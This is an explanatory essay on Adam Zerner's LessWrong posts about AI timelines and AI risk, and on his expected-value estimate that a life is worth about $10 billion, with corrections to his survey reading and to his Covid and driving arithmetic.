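# Adam Zerner's writing on AI timelines and AI risk

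## Who is Adam Zerner, and what has Zerner written and asked about AI?

Adam Zerner is a web programmer in the United States who writes on LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason well. Most of Zerner's posts are on subjects other than AI, including web design, start-ups, cycling, conversational manners and everyday grievances. The one long piece on AI is *How much should we value life?* (2021), in which Zerner takes expert forecasts of superintelligent machines at face value and arrives at an expected lifespan of some 10,000 years. The rest of Zerner's writing on AI consists of five questions put to an AI safety researcher in 2015, only two of them about existential risk, and roughly seven short notes. This small record is more useful for seeing how a thoughtful outsider tries to work out what AI means for an ordinary life than as a source of news about AI.

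LessWrong grew up around the Sequences, essays on rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote over two years, about one a day. Yudkowsky is also among the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, one of the forum's main subjects. Zerner read most of the Sequences in college and has gone back to them several times since.

On LessWrong, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI far more capable than any human. Zerner uses "the singularity" to mean the arrival of ASI and the rapid change that follows. AI timelines are forecasts of when AGI or ASI will arrive. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many LessWrong writers consider AI an existential risk because of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI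 pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of $100 has an expected value of $10. Zerner built, alone, a web app called Premium Poker Tools that runs simulations for poker players. Poker is largely a matter of betting on such averages, so the idea was hardly new to Zerner when writing the 2021 post. A large enough prize dominates the average even when it is unlikely, which matters a great deal in that post.

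None of this amounts to training in AI. On whether and when the singularity will come, Zerner writes in *How much should we value life?*: "I'm just a guy who writes bad JavaScript code for a living." Zerner gives this as the reason for deferring to surveys of experts. Zerner also disclaims originality, describing the post as "gluing together the work that others have done". That seems fair, but choosing whose work to use also takes judgement, and an outsider has to choose without expert knowledge.

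### Questions for Nate Soares

The earliest item dates from June 2015 and is on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Zerner's account there, adamzerner, has six comments and three points of karma, a score based on other users' votes. Five of the comments are questions to Nate Soares, who had that month become executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the technical problems of long-term AI safety. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* ("ask me anything"), Soares (2015) offered to spend three hours on 11 June answering questions about MIRI, personal history or anything else. Another participant told Soares that LessWrong, where Zerner was a regular, had been a significant source of recruits for MIRI's kind of work, apparently including Soares.

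Zerner asked Soares two personal questions about existential risk. One was "How does existential risk affect you emotionally? If negatively, how do you cope?" In the other, Zerner recalled reading that Soares had planned to change the world through economic or political influence before realising that existential risk was more important. "The same thing happened to me," Zerner wrote, and asked what the experience was like and how long the change of mind took. Zerner had probably read this in Soares's essay *On Saving the World*, which another questioner mentioned in the same session. Zerner also asked about Soares's contrarian beliefs, other changes of mind, and whether a terminal value (something a person wants for its own sake) could ever be "rational".

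Soares answered more than thirty questions that day, but none of these. The only reply came from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who responded to the question on terminal values by asking what kind of rationality Zerner had in mind, and no one answered him.

Some of Soares's replies to other people come close to answering Zerner's questions, though. Asked about moral relativism, Soares replied that people can be wrong about what they value, because there are facts about it, but that these facts are about the person and not about "the stars or the void". On that view, nothing outside us makes a terminal value rational. Asked for the probability that humanity or a good successor species survives the next thousand years, Soares wrote "Not great", but this forecast doesn't answer Zerner's question about feelings. Soares also gave a 90% interval of 5 to 80 years for the arrival of AI, assuming no global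 catastrophe first, and added that this amounted to not knowing.

Soares's most relevant answer to Zerner's change of mind was a reply to someone else, who asked which work on existential risk was most neglected. Soares named policy and international coordination, because someone has to make sure an aligned AI actually gets built, and that is much harder during an international arms race. Political influence can therefore be a way to lower the risk, so the choice between the two looks less stark than Zerner's question implies.

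As far as Zerner's public writing shows, the change of mind did not lead to a job in the field. In the same session, a software developer asked what to study in order to help, and Soares recommended foundations in set theory or type theory, a standard AI textbook, probability, logic and causal models, then MIRI's list of open problems. Zerner does not report having followed this path, and six years later was still writing JavaScript for a living. Zerner may have had good reasons to rank the problem first and still leave it to others, but does not spell them out.

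Zerner did later give a partial answer on the emotional side. In *How much should we value life?*, Zerner begins by admitting to having largely ignored the question of how long to expect to live, partly because thinking about mortality is scary and seemed to have no short-term benefit. Zerner reconsidered after suspecting that the answer might affect current decisions, such as whether to drive. In a separate note, Zerner argues that people should write with far more emotion, because emotion is evidence about what the writer believes. Read that way, the question to Soares sought evidence of how bad the person running the institute thinks things are, based on how that person feels.

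### Short notes on alignment and the AI companies

The rest of Zerner's writing on AI consists of notes, several of them half-formed. Two concern how to explain alignment to people outside the field. Zerner proposes Goodhart's law as an analogy for audiences in business and politics, who already know how hard it is to get an organisation to do what they want. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Zerner also uses the example of Facebook's feed. An engineer who wants to show people the best posts might rank them by upvotes, page views and replies, but vicious quarrels score very well on all three.

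The analogy explains part of the problem well, namely what happens when somebody writes down the wrong target. It does less to explain the difficulty that Soares stressed in 2015, which remains even when the target is simple and known. Given unlimited computing power, Soares still would not have known how to write a program that reliably pursued the goal of making as much diamond as possible. A manager who has read about Goodhart's law may conclude from the analogy that alignment is a matter of choosing better metrics.

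AI researchers distinguish capabilities (what a system can do) from alignment, and Zerner also suggests applying the distinction to technology in general, citing the Amish as a model. Zerner recalls from Cal Newport's book *Digital Minimalism* that the Amish are not against technology, but research a new device and have small groups try it before deciding whether it does more good than harm. In another note, which starts from a podcast on Buddhism, Zerner wonders whether an end to suffering, if anyone achieved it, might be a solution to existential risk.

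Two further notes are about getting more alignment research done. One responds to an essay arguing that alignment researchers do not "stack," meaning that four times as many skilled people would not finish the work in a quarter of the time, because each strong newcomer sets off in a new direction. Zerner replied that somebody could check whether intellectual progress stacks in other fields, that this would not take an Einstein, and that there ought to be a backlog of such tasks for people to pick up. A backlog is a programmer's idea, and a sensible way to use people of ordinary talent. But if the essay was right, the field is short of people who can find a promising direction, and a backlog would not produce more of them.

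In the other note, Zerner proposes "Mustachian grants," named after the frugality blogger Mr. Money Mustache. Effective altruists had reportedly had more money than good uses for it, but the objection to paying anyone who wanted to do alignment research was that the money would attract cheats. Zerner suggests grants of about $25,000 a year, which would be too small to be worth cheating for. Better still, in Zerner's view, would be a place in a shared house with meals, health care and a small stipend, where a freeloader would be easy to spot.

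A commenter replied that most of the waste would come not from cheats but from well-meaning people who could not produce enough to justify even a small grant. The commenter added that the spare money was gone, and Zerner asked whether the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 was the reason. Zerner also argued that anyone willing to live in a commune of alignment researchers would probably be highly motivated, if slightly less likely to be competent, and that at around $20,000 per person per year, residents would not have to produce much to justify the funding. The commenter then agreed that the house made fraud much less likely, but said it also made the scheme much less likely to attract effective people who were not already interested. The commenter's point about incentives seems right to me, and Zerner's case for the house rests on a guess about who would move in.

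That last point is hard to get around, since the case for the house rests on a guess about who would move in.

Zerner wrote the most recent note after seeing the headline of a post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, but, by Zerner's own account, without reading the post itself. The discussion under it concerned the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied a stricter tier of safeguards as a precaution, before determining whether the model required them. Zerner had noticed similar posts before and wondered whether a watchdog organisation should officially track such things and keep a "wall of shame", so that breaking a promise would hurt a company more.

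The best criticism of any of the short notes came from someone who was already tracking the companies' conduct. The critic argued that a wall of shame discourages companies from making commitments that anyone could check. It would also list a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some of them, but not one that never makes any, though the first tends to be better. One suggested fix was a colour-coded table that would rank kept promises highest, then promises alone, then silence. The reply was that nearly all the commitments are too vague for this, and that statements about the future are so easy to make that a tracker does better to look at other things. A reduced version of Zerner's idea survived, as the same critic offered to advise, and perhaps hire, someone willing to handle the publicity. The subject was still current in 2026, when almost all mainstream coverage framed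 a revision of Anthropic's safety policy as a retreat from its core promises, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### Two habits of argument

Zerner's comments on other people's posts show how Zerner thinks an argument should be judged. In a discussion of an essay by Yudkowsky on poverty, one reader said the essay would have been much stronger with evidence for its empirical claims. Zerner disagreed, citing the hierarchy of disagreement by the essayist and investor Paul Graham, which ranks responses from name-calling at the bottom to refutation of the central point at the top. The essay's central point was that people who have plenty of everything except one necessity are still poor. Yudkowsky illustrated it with an imaginary place, Anoxan, whose residents are short of oxygen. Zerner found the illustration persuasive and did not expect a survey of psychology research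 to change much. The essay had also begun as a tweet, and Zerner expects fewer citations in an early sketch than in a finished piece.

The other side said this would encourage the Gish gallop, the debating trick of burying an opponent under more weak arguments than anyone has time to answer. If side points do not count against an author, the author can pile them up without penalty. Zerner conceded that this could happen where standards of discussion are very poor, but guessed that a standard of about three out of ten would prevent it and that LessWrong was well above that. The rule suits an essay built on one intuition better than it suits a calculation, where an input that looks like a side point may determine the result.

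Zerner also likes unfinished work. Around May 2024, after listening to a podcast about LessOnline, a festival for LessWrong readers, Zerner wrote that the forum should have more discussion posts, which would introduce a topic, offer a few initial thoughts and ask for other people's. Zerner reasoned that friends already do this by text message or at meetups, and that a public post would reach more people who might have something useful to add. The obvious drawback is a front page full of low-quality posts, so Zerner would have authors label them and let readers filter them out.

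This partly explains why the notes on AI look the way they do. Zerner has observed that a few of the posts proved useful to people while a large majority did not, and that it is hard to predict which ones will, so it makes sense to publish freely. But after a stretch of writing many quick notes and few full posts, Zerner wondered whether an idea published minutes earlier might have grown into something better without the quick format, or might never have been written.

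## How did Zerner judge AI timelines and the odds of a good outcome without expertise?

Zerner needed to estimate the chance of still being alive when ASI arrives and the chance that its arrival turns out well. Zerner collected what experts had said rather than working out either number from first principles, asked whether experts can predict such things at all, and then adjusted the numbers by feel. Zerner warns of "handwavvy math" in the post but shows every step, so readers can check them.

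### The surveys

Most of Zerner's inputs come from one survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which he quotes from an article by the blogger Tim Urban. In 2012 and 2013 the two philosophers asked AI experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a milestone that Urban and Zerner both treat as AGI. The median expert saw a 10% chance of this by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median expert also gave a 10% chance that superintelligence (ASI) would follow within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. The survey hadn't asked how long a 50% chance would take, so Urban guessed twenty years, as his article makes clear. He added that to 2040 and got 2060 for ASI, the date on which Zerner's whole calculation rests.

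For a second opinion, Zerner turned to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. It gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, or by about 2061. Zerner thought this close enough to count as corroboration, which is generous, since 2061 is 21 years later than 2040. Part of the gap probably comes from the survey's definition, which is a harder test. But Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, which is logically almost the same question, and got a 50% chance within 122 years. Since a change of wording can add 77 years, rough agreement between two surveys is weak evidence.

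Zerner's post also lacks some details of the surveys. It gives their sizes as 550 and 1,634 people, but those are the numbers invited, and only 170 and 352 replied. Of the 170 replies to Müller and Bostrom, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, a group likely to think AGI fairly near. The most-cited AI authors were more cautious. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2050, and they gave even odds of superintelligence within thirty years after that, so Urban's method would have produced 2080. The published medians also exclude respondents who ticked "never", as 16.5% did for the 90% date.

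The guess of 2060 may still have been reasonable, but it could easily be wrong by decades, and that matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether a 30-year-old will live to see it.

### Can experts predict this at all?

Zerner asked himself this question and looked for an answer in *When will AI be created?*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser (2013) on MIRI's website. Muehlhauser thought we should expect experts to predict AI timelines badly, partly because they get no feedback on such predictions. One of his sources, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), had found that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

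AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* later reported that the comparison had sorted predictions by whether they appealed to expert authority, so it is weak evidence on whether experts do better than amateurs. There are still other reasons to doubt expert predictions. People who expect AI soon are more likely to go into the field, and according to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, the resulting bias appears to be decades.

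The record on narrower predictions is more encouraging. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's forecasts with events some years later. In 2019, as the researchers had expected, an AI could play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In 2022, four years earlier than expected, an AI could explain its moves in a computer game. But predicting poker three years ahead is much easier than predicting AGI 45 years ahead.

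Muehlhauser's own rule was that nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. Zerner adopted this rule, writing "I trust Luke. I trust MIRI." He also weighed the planning fallacy (people expect projects to finish sooner than they do) against the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, and leaned slightly towards thinking that AI would come later than the experts said.

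However, Zerner then went back to the survey dates and did not use the rule again. The rule is consistent with a 65% chance that AI is more than a century away. It is also consistent with a forecast that puts a third of the probability on the next 30 years, a third spread evenly over the following 70 years, and a third on everything later. Under that forecast, a 30-year-old who lives to 100 has about a 52% chance of seeing AGI and a lower chance of seeing ASI. Zerner's figure for ASI over the same lifespan is 70%.

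### From 50% to 90%

In *How much should we value life?*, Zerner estimates the chance that a person aged 30 in 2021 will live to see ASI. That person will be about 70 in 2060. If there is a 50% chance of ASI by then, and the person is still alive, the chance of seeing it is at least 50%. Zerner reasons that people live to about 85, which adds another 15 years, so he raises the chance to 60%. Someone born in 1991 should outlive someone born in 1936, so he raises the lifespan to 100 and the chance to 70%. Finally, he reasons that technology improves exponentially and that AGI should bring large medical advances before ASI arrives, so he raises the lifespan to 150 and the chance to 90%.

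The last step is the weakest because Zerner treats how long a person must wait for ASI and how long they will live as independent, when both depend on how fast AI progresses. The extra fifty years matter only if ASI comes after about 2090, but in most scenarios where ASI is that late, AGI is late too, and so are the medical advances that were supposed to keep the person alive.

Zerner defends his 90% figure by saying that a true figure of 60% would hardly change the conclusion, because only orders of magnitude matter. He is right about the arithmetic, since replacing 90% with 60% cuts the final answer by a third. But this also makes his elaborate reasoning for going from 50% to 90% mostly unnecessary.

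Zerner again used Müller and Bostrom's survey to estimate the odds of a good outcome. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance that the long-run effect of AGI would be extremely good, 28% that it would be good on balance, 17% that it would be roughly neutral, 13% that it would be bad on balance, and 18% that it would be an existential catastrophe. Zerner thought a neutral result was less likely with ASI and dropped it. That left a 52 / (52 + 31), or 63%, chance of a good outcome, which Zerner rounded down to 60%.

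Zerner's calculation has to count "good on balance" as a world in which people live for 100,000 years, which is a stretch. Using only the two extreme answers gives 24 / (24 + 18), or 57%, so the ratio stays about the same. But only 24% of the probability was on an extremely good outcome. Zerner also had a second survey available but did not use it here. In it, Grace and colleagues reported medians of 45% for the two good outcomes together and 15% for the two bad ones, and the same calculation with those figures gives 75%.

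### Professor Quirrell objects

Zerner then brings in an imaginary critic, Professor Quirrell, a deeply cynical character in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Quirrell objects that humans with powerful technology are like a toddler with a machine gun, and will probably end the world before anyone builds ASI. He also objects that Zerner knows alignment is hard but is not acting on that knowledge. Because it is hard, Quirrell argues, people will rush to build ASI without having solved it. He would put the chance of living to the singularity and the chance of its being good at 10% each.

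The first objection was valid, because Zerner had considered only death from natural causes. Müller and Bostrom had told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, in a question that Urban quotes in full. Zerner looked for estimates of existential risk this century and found about 1% from the philosopher Will MacAskill, one in six from the philosopher Toby Ord, a median of 19% for extinction in a 2008 conference poll, and Bostrom's opinion that anything below 25% would be misguided. He settled on 30%, but allowed that it might be more like 80%. Adding the earlier 10% for natural causes to the 30% gives a 40% chance of dying before the singularity and a 60% chance of living to see it.

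Some of that 30% is the risk from misaligned AI, which Zerner counts again under bad outcomes. He noticed the double counting and treated it as offset by the risk of wars and pandemics that could kill an individual without wiping out humanity. That seems fine for a calculation this rough.

The second objection was harder to turn into a number. Zerner wondered whether the surveyed experts had underestimated the difficulty of alignment, and decided that Yudkowsky's opinion would be a good reason to lower the 60%. Zerner remembered a pessimistic Twitter thread but couldn't find it, and concluded that Yudkowsky's pessimism "doesn't seem too different from the mainstream". Zerner still lowered the figure to 40%, as a rough guess.

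In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, which was what Zerner had been looking for. The main reason is that people normally solve hard technical problems by failing and trying again, but the first serious failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible in principle, and guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future we could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But on the course we were on, he thought even a significant chance of any survivors was too much to expect, and he would have accepted an AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

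Had Zerner deferred to that, the 40% would have fallen to nearly zero. Relying on trusted people has a serious weakness, because it depends on what they happen to have written down and whether you can find it. Inventing a critic only partly helps, since Quirrell could remind Zerner of arguments he had neglected but couldn't tell him what Yudkowsky believed.

### The dispute over accelerating returns

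The step from a 100-year life to a 150-year one relies on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that advanced societies progress faster because they are more advanced. Zerner quotes Urban's illustration at length. In it, a man from 1750 brought to 2015 might die of shock, but to shock someone as badly, he would have to bring a person from about 12,000 BC to 1750.

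One reader disputed this. An exponential curve doubles at a fixed interval and never reaches infinity, so it doesn't produce a singularity. A singularity requires faster growth, such as 1/(T − t), where T is its date and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On a curve like that, a long slowdown shortly before T can't be dismissed as noise, and the reader pointed out that the doubling time of the world economy had been getting longer since 1960. The trends behind Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, had also been flattening one after another, starting with processor speed in 2006.

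The reader also conceded that none of this affected Zerner's conclusion. If growth were zero until the day ASI arrived and then exploded, the result would be the same as long as the date didn't change. Zerner agreed that accelerating returns made only a small difference to the chance of living to the singularity, and replied to the rest, "I unfortunately don't understand it enough to really be able to respond, sorry."

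That was an honest answer, and the concession is nearly right. Accelerating returns accounted for the rise from 70% to 90%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The point about infinity is also a stronger objection to Kurzweil than to Zerner, whose singularity doesn't need any curve to reach infinity.

Zerner later commented on a post which held that almost all growth is exponential, objecting that it stated the claim without arguing for it. In Zerner's view, a proper argument would give some deep reason why growth should be proportional to a thing's current size, then examples from various fields, and then counterexamples. Zerner's own 2021 post partly meets this standard, since Kurzweil's law offers a reason and Urban supplies examples, but it leaves the counterexamples to the reader.

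### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) is the closest thing to an update of Zerner's surveys. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 2047.

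The milestone differs from those in the older surveys. It requires an AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, where Müller and Bostrom asked only for a typical human, but it leaves out physical work, which Grace and colleagues included. Multiplying the panel's medians together gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures support Zerner's early steps fairly well, although Zerner was asking about ASI.

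Other forecasters expect it much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned that people who argue about timelines often mean different milestones.

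The June panel's forecast of about a 50% chance of AGI in the next 30 years still fits Muehlhauser's rule. Lifland and colleagues' forecast is hard to reconcile with the rule, since they give up to 65% to the next 14 months and would surely give more than 70% to the next 30 years. MIRI's researchers have also changed their view. They now think timelines of 5 or 10 years are more likely than 30, according to MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*

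Someone who was 30 in 2021 has nearly the same chance of being alive when ASI arrives whether it comes in 2028 or 2050. The odds of a good outcome matter more, and estimates of those still differ widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Zerner's 40% chance of a good outcome leaves 60% for a bad one, which is far more pessimistic than the typical surveyed researcher's estimate and fairly close to Irving's.

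## What did Zerner conclude a life is worth, and is the calculation right?

Zerner's final answer is about $10 billion, roughly a thousand times the usual figure. The model is a single multiplication:

value of a life = chance of living to the singularity × chance that it turns out well × years lived afterwards × value of each of those years

Zerner took the two probabilities from the expert surveys and adjusted them by feel. He multiplied them by the number of years to get an expected number of years lived after the singularity, then used the last input to convert those years into dollars.

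For that last step, Zerner borrows the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) from health economics, which is a year of life weighted by how good it is. He takes $200,000 as the normal price of a good year, so fifty good years are worth the familiar $10 million. This is close to the official US Department of Transportation figures of $11.8 million for 2021 and $14.2 million for 2025. Zerner invents the singularity-adjusted life year (SALY) for years after a good singularity. He suspects that a SALY would be worth at least a hundred ordinary years, but he finds this hard to take seriously and settles on $500,000 per SALY.

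He runs the model three times in *How much should we value life?*

| Run | Chance of reaching it | Chance it is good | Years afterwards | Value per year | Value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 90% | 60% | 100,000 | $500,000 | $27 billion |
| Professor Quirrell, the pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| Revised estimate | 60% | 40% | 100,000 | $500,000 | $12 billion |

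The multiplication is correct in all three. The revised run implies 24,000 expected years, more than the 10,000 Zerner mentions at the start, which comes from a simpler calculation (a 10% chance of 100,000 years).

Quirrell's version of the calculation supports Zerner less than it seems to. Zerner is reassured that even a deep pessimist gets ten times the usual $10 million. But the probabilities and lifespans Quirrell assumes give only 100 expected years after the singularity, and most of the tenfold increase comes from valuing each of those years at $1 million. At Zerner's own $500,000 per year, Quirrell's answer would be $50 million.

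Zerner leaves out the years before the singularity, which he values at about $20 million, a negligible amount next to $12 billion. He also values a bad singularity at zero, assuming that anyone who found it unbearable could choose to die. Earlier in 2021, in *is driving worth the risk*, he had counted a bad year as a loss of $500,000, which lowered the average value of a year after the singularity to about $100,000. With a 10% chance of living 100,000 years, that made a life worth $1 billion.

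### Cryonics

All of this assumes that death is final. Cryonics means freezing a person at death in the hope of later revival, and if it works, someone who dies early loses very little. In Zerner's example, a person dies in 2020, the singularity comes in 2220, and revival becomes possible in 2230. That person loses 210 years out of 100,000. Zerner was hugely relieved when he realised this, because he could stop being so cautious, but then he remembered that cryonics might not work.

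He put the chance of success at 30%, on thin evidence. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle had given a figure above 85%, but only if preservation was good, nanotechnology worked and there was no dystopia. A group of scientists had called revival a credible possibility, though Zerner noticed suspiciously few neuroscientists among them. Several people he respects had also signed up.

If there is a 30% chance of revival, you lose only 70% as much by dying. Zerner multiplied the 24% chance of reaching a good singularity by 70%, got 16.8%, and used that to calculate a value of $8.4 billion before noticing that he could have taken 70% of $12 billion. He then chose $10 billion as a round number between $8.4 billion and $12 billion.

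This helps someone who has already signed up decide how careful to be. Zerner's inputs can also be used to work out whether signing up is worthwhile. Cryonics helps if a person dies of ordinary causes before the singularity (10%), humanity survives (70%), the singularity goes well (40%) and revival works (30%). Together these give a 0.84% chance of living 100,000 years, and that chance is worth $420 million. Even if the chance of revival were a hundred times lower, signing up would be worth over $4 million, far more than it costs. Because the model favors signing up at almost any chance of revival, it probably sets the value of something too high.

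### Covid and driving

The microCOVID Project's *White Paper » Section 2* defines a microCOVID as a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. Zerner used 0.004% as the chance that an infection would kill a healthy, vaccinated 30-year-old. One microCOVID therefore carries a 4-in-100-billion chance of death, which costs $0.40 if a life is worth $10 billion. Eating indoors in his area was about 1,000 microCOVIDs, or $400, which he thought clearly wasn't worth it. Even at $40, he would almost always have avoided it.

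The arithmetic is right, though the $400 depends heavily on how much Covid is around. In Santa Clara County, California, the risk from an indoor meal rose sevenfold within one week, according to the microCOVID Project's *The Delta Variant*. A person could also skip the meal for reasons unrelated to the singularity. The San Francisco housemates who started the microCOVID Project called a 1,000-microCOVID activity "borderline reckless", partly because they wanted to avoid spreading the disease.

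Zerner's calculation leaves out harm to others and long Covid. The microCOVID Project considered long Covid more likely than death to harm vaccinated people at low risk. Leaving out long Covid makes sense given the dollar values Zerner uses. When a reader raised a similar point about car injuries, he calculated that an injury that halved the value of fifty ordinary years would cost $5 million, compared with $1 billion for death.

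His price is still high by LessWrong's standards. In the discussion of *COVID/Delta advice I'm currently giving to friends*, one user guessed that a microCOVID had cost under 10 cents in late 2020, and said $100,000 to avoid Covid for certain seemed "pretty pricey". Zerner's 40 cents per microCOVID implies paying $400,000 for the same certainty.

Zerner's figure for the cost of driving should be ten times higher. He used a rate of one death per 100 million vehicle miles, which is close to the 2025 rate of 1.10 reported in the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). If a life is worth $10 billion, that rate puts the cost at $100 a mile, but Zerner wrote $10. He then assumed that a careful driver runs a quarter of the average risk, and got $2.50 a mile instead of $25. He repeated the $2.50 in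 the comments, and nobody corrected it.

His earlier post, *is driving worth the risk*, offers a way to check. There he took the annual rate of 11.18 road deaths per 100,000 Americans and valued each life at $10 million, which comes to $1,118 per person per year. He rounded this to $1,000 and cut it to $250 for a careful driver. At $10 billion a life, the $250 becomes $250,000 a year. The two death rates imply about 11,000 miles of driving per person per year, so a careful mile costs about $23, or $25 without the rounding.

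A reader of the same post used different data, in which a one-in-a-million chance of death corresponds to 132 miles of driving for people in passenger vehicles and 548 miles for the safest class. At $10 billion a life, those figures give $76 and $18 a mile. They also support Zerner's guess that careful drivers face about a quarter of the risk.

Because of the slip, Zerner understates his own case against driving. He thought $2.50 a mile, about the price of an Uber, was starting to seem reasonable. An Uber passenger, though, runs the risk of a crash on top of the fare. At $2.50 a mile, a 10-mile trip comes to $25, but the correct figure is $250. His guesses of $1 a mile for slow local trips and $5 for the highway should be $10 and $50. The correction also makes it easier to see that the meal he ruled out is no more dangerous than sixteen miles of careful driving.

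The earlier post contains an error in the other direction. Zerner tried valuing a life at $50 billion and calculated the cost of a year of driving as $5.59 million, but forgot the reduction for a careful driver, which would have lowered the cost to $1.4 million.

### Which input decides the answer

Zerner argues that he has plenty of room for error, because even if $27 billion were a hundred times too high, a life would still be worth far more than $10 million. But the value also has to be high enough to change what a person does, and the corrected prices show roughly how high that is.

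| Value of a life | Indoor meal | One mile, average driver | One mile, careful driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.025 |
| $100 million | $4 | $1 | $0.25 |
| $1 billion | $40 | $10 | $2.50 |
| $10 billion | $400 | $100 | $25 |

If a life were worth $100 million, most people would keep eating out and driving, perhaps a little less often. At $1 billion, they would have to think hard about both. Zerner says careful driving is starting to look reasonable, which fits a value of $1 billion, not $10 billion.

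Changing the two probabilities can change the result considerably, but only within limits. The combined chance of reaching a good singularity is 54% in Zerner's first estimate and 1% in Quirrell's. With the other inputs unchanged, it would have to fall to 2% to make a life worth $1 billion, and to 1 in 5,000 to bring the value back to $10 million. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might accept odds that low, but the surveyed experts gave much higher ones.

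The 100,000-year figure could be wrong by much more. Zerner looked for expert estimates and found none, so he considered figures from a trillion years down to 100 and picked 100,000 for now, which he considers conservative. He argues that even Quirrell should allow a 1-in-1,000 chance of living 10 billion years, which works out to an expected 10 million years. Using that number in the revised calculation would make a life worth $1.2 trillion.

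Other assumptions can just as easily lower the figure. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) estimates lifespan from death rates. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, people would live about 1,400 years on average. With that lifespan, Zerner's revised calculation gives 24% × 1,400 × $500,000, or $168 million. The risk from the indoor meal then costs about $7 and the risk from a carefully driven mile 42 cents, which removes most of the case for giving them up.

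Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, and people might one day live as uploaded minds with backup copies. So Zerner's 100,000 years isn't absurd, but it requires a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, one-seventieth of a healthy 20-year-old's. At the rate in Zerner's earlier post, road deaths alone would limit the average life to about 9,000 years. For his figure to be right, nearly every kind of fatal accident would have to disappear. His only argument for the figure is that ASI would be extremely powerful.

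Zerner understood Bostrom and others to expect immortality, and he considered using infinity as the value. He could have discounted for the chance that they were wrong, but any percentage of infinity is still infinity, and "that's an idea even I am not ready to take seriously." Stopping there is awkward because his post asks readers to practise what LessWrong calls taking ideas seriously, which means following an accepted belief to all its consequences.

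A better reason to leave infinity out is that an infinitely valuable life would make any reduction in risk worth any price. The formula then couldn't help anyone choose between driving and flying, since both carry some risk. Bostrom also sets such cases aside, noting that expected lifespan might otherwise be infinite with or without AGI.

### Hypocrisy and the bubble

Zerner expected a popular comment to accuse him of hypocrisy, on the grounds that he already takes larger risks than the ones he warns about and that anyone who really valued life at $10 billion might as well live in a bubble. He replies that taking those larger risks doesn't make it a bad idea to avoid the smaller ones, just as having eaten pizza many times, though a mistake, doesn't make it a bad idea to choose salad over Chinese food.

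That deals with hypocrisy, but the critic may have a better point, that people's behaviour is evidence of what they value. A reader of *is driving worth the risk* had a personal Covid limit of 200 microCOVIDs a week, which the reader equated to a two-in-a-million chance of death, and concluded that someone comfortable with that risk should be comfortable driving 264 miles a week. Zerner answered that people are inconsistent and often choose badly, so if driving turned out to be a terrible idea, the reader should reconsider the Covid limit. He may be right, but the inconsistency could equally be a reason to doubt the $10 billion figure.

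The bubble is harder to dismiss. At $10 billion a life, a healthy 20-year-old's 0.07% annual risk of death costs $7 million a year, or about $19,000 a day. Zerner admitted that he hadn't researched everyday risks other than cars and Covid, and asked readers to tell him about them, though at that value the research would have been worth far more than skipping dinner.

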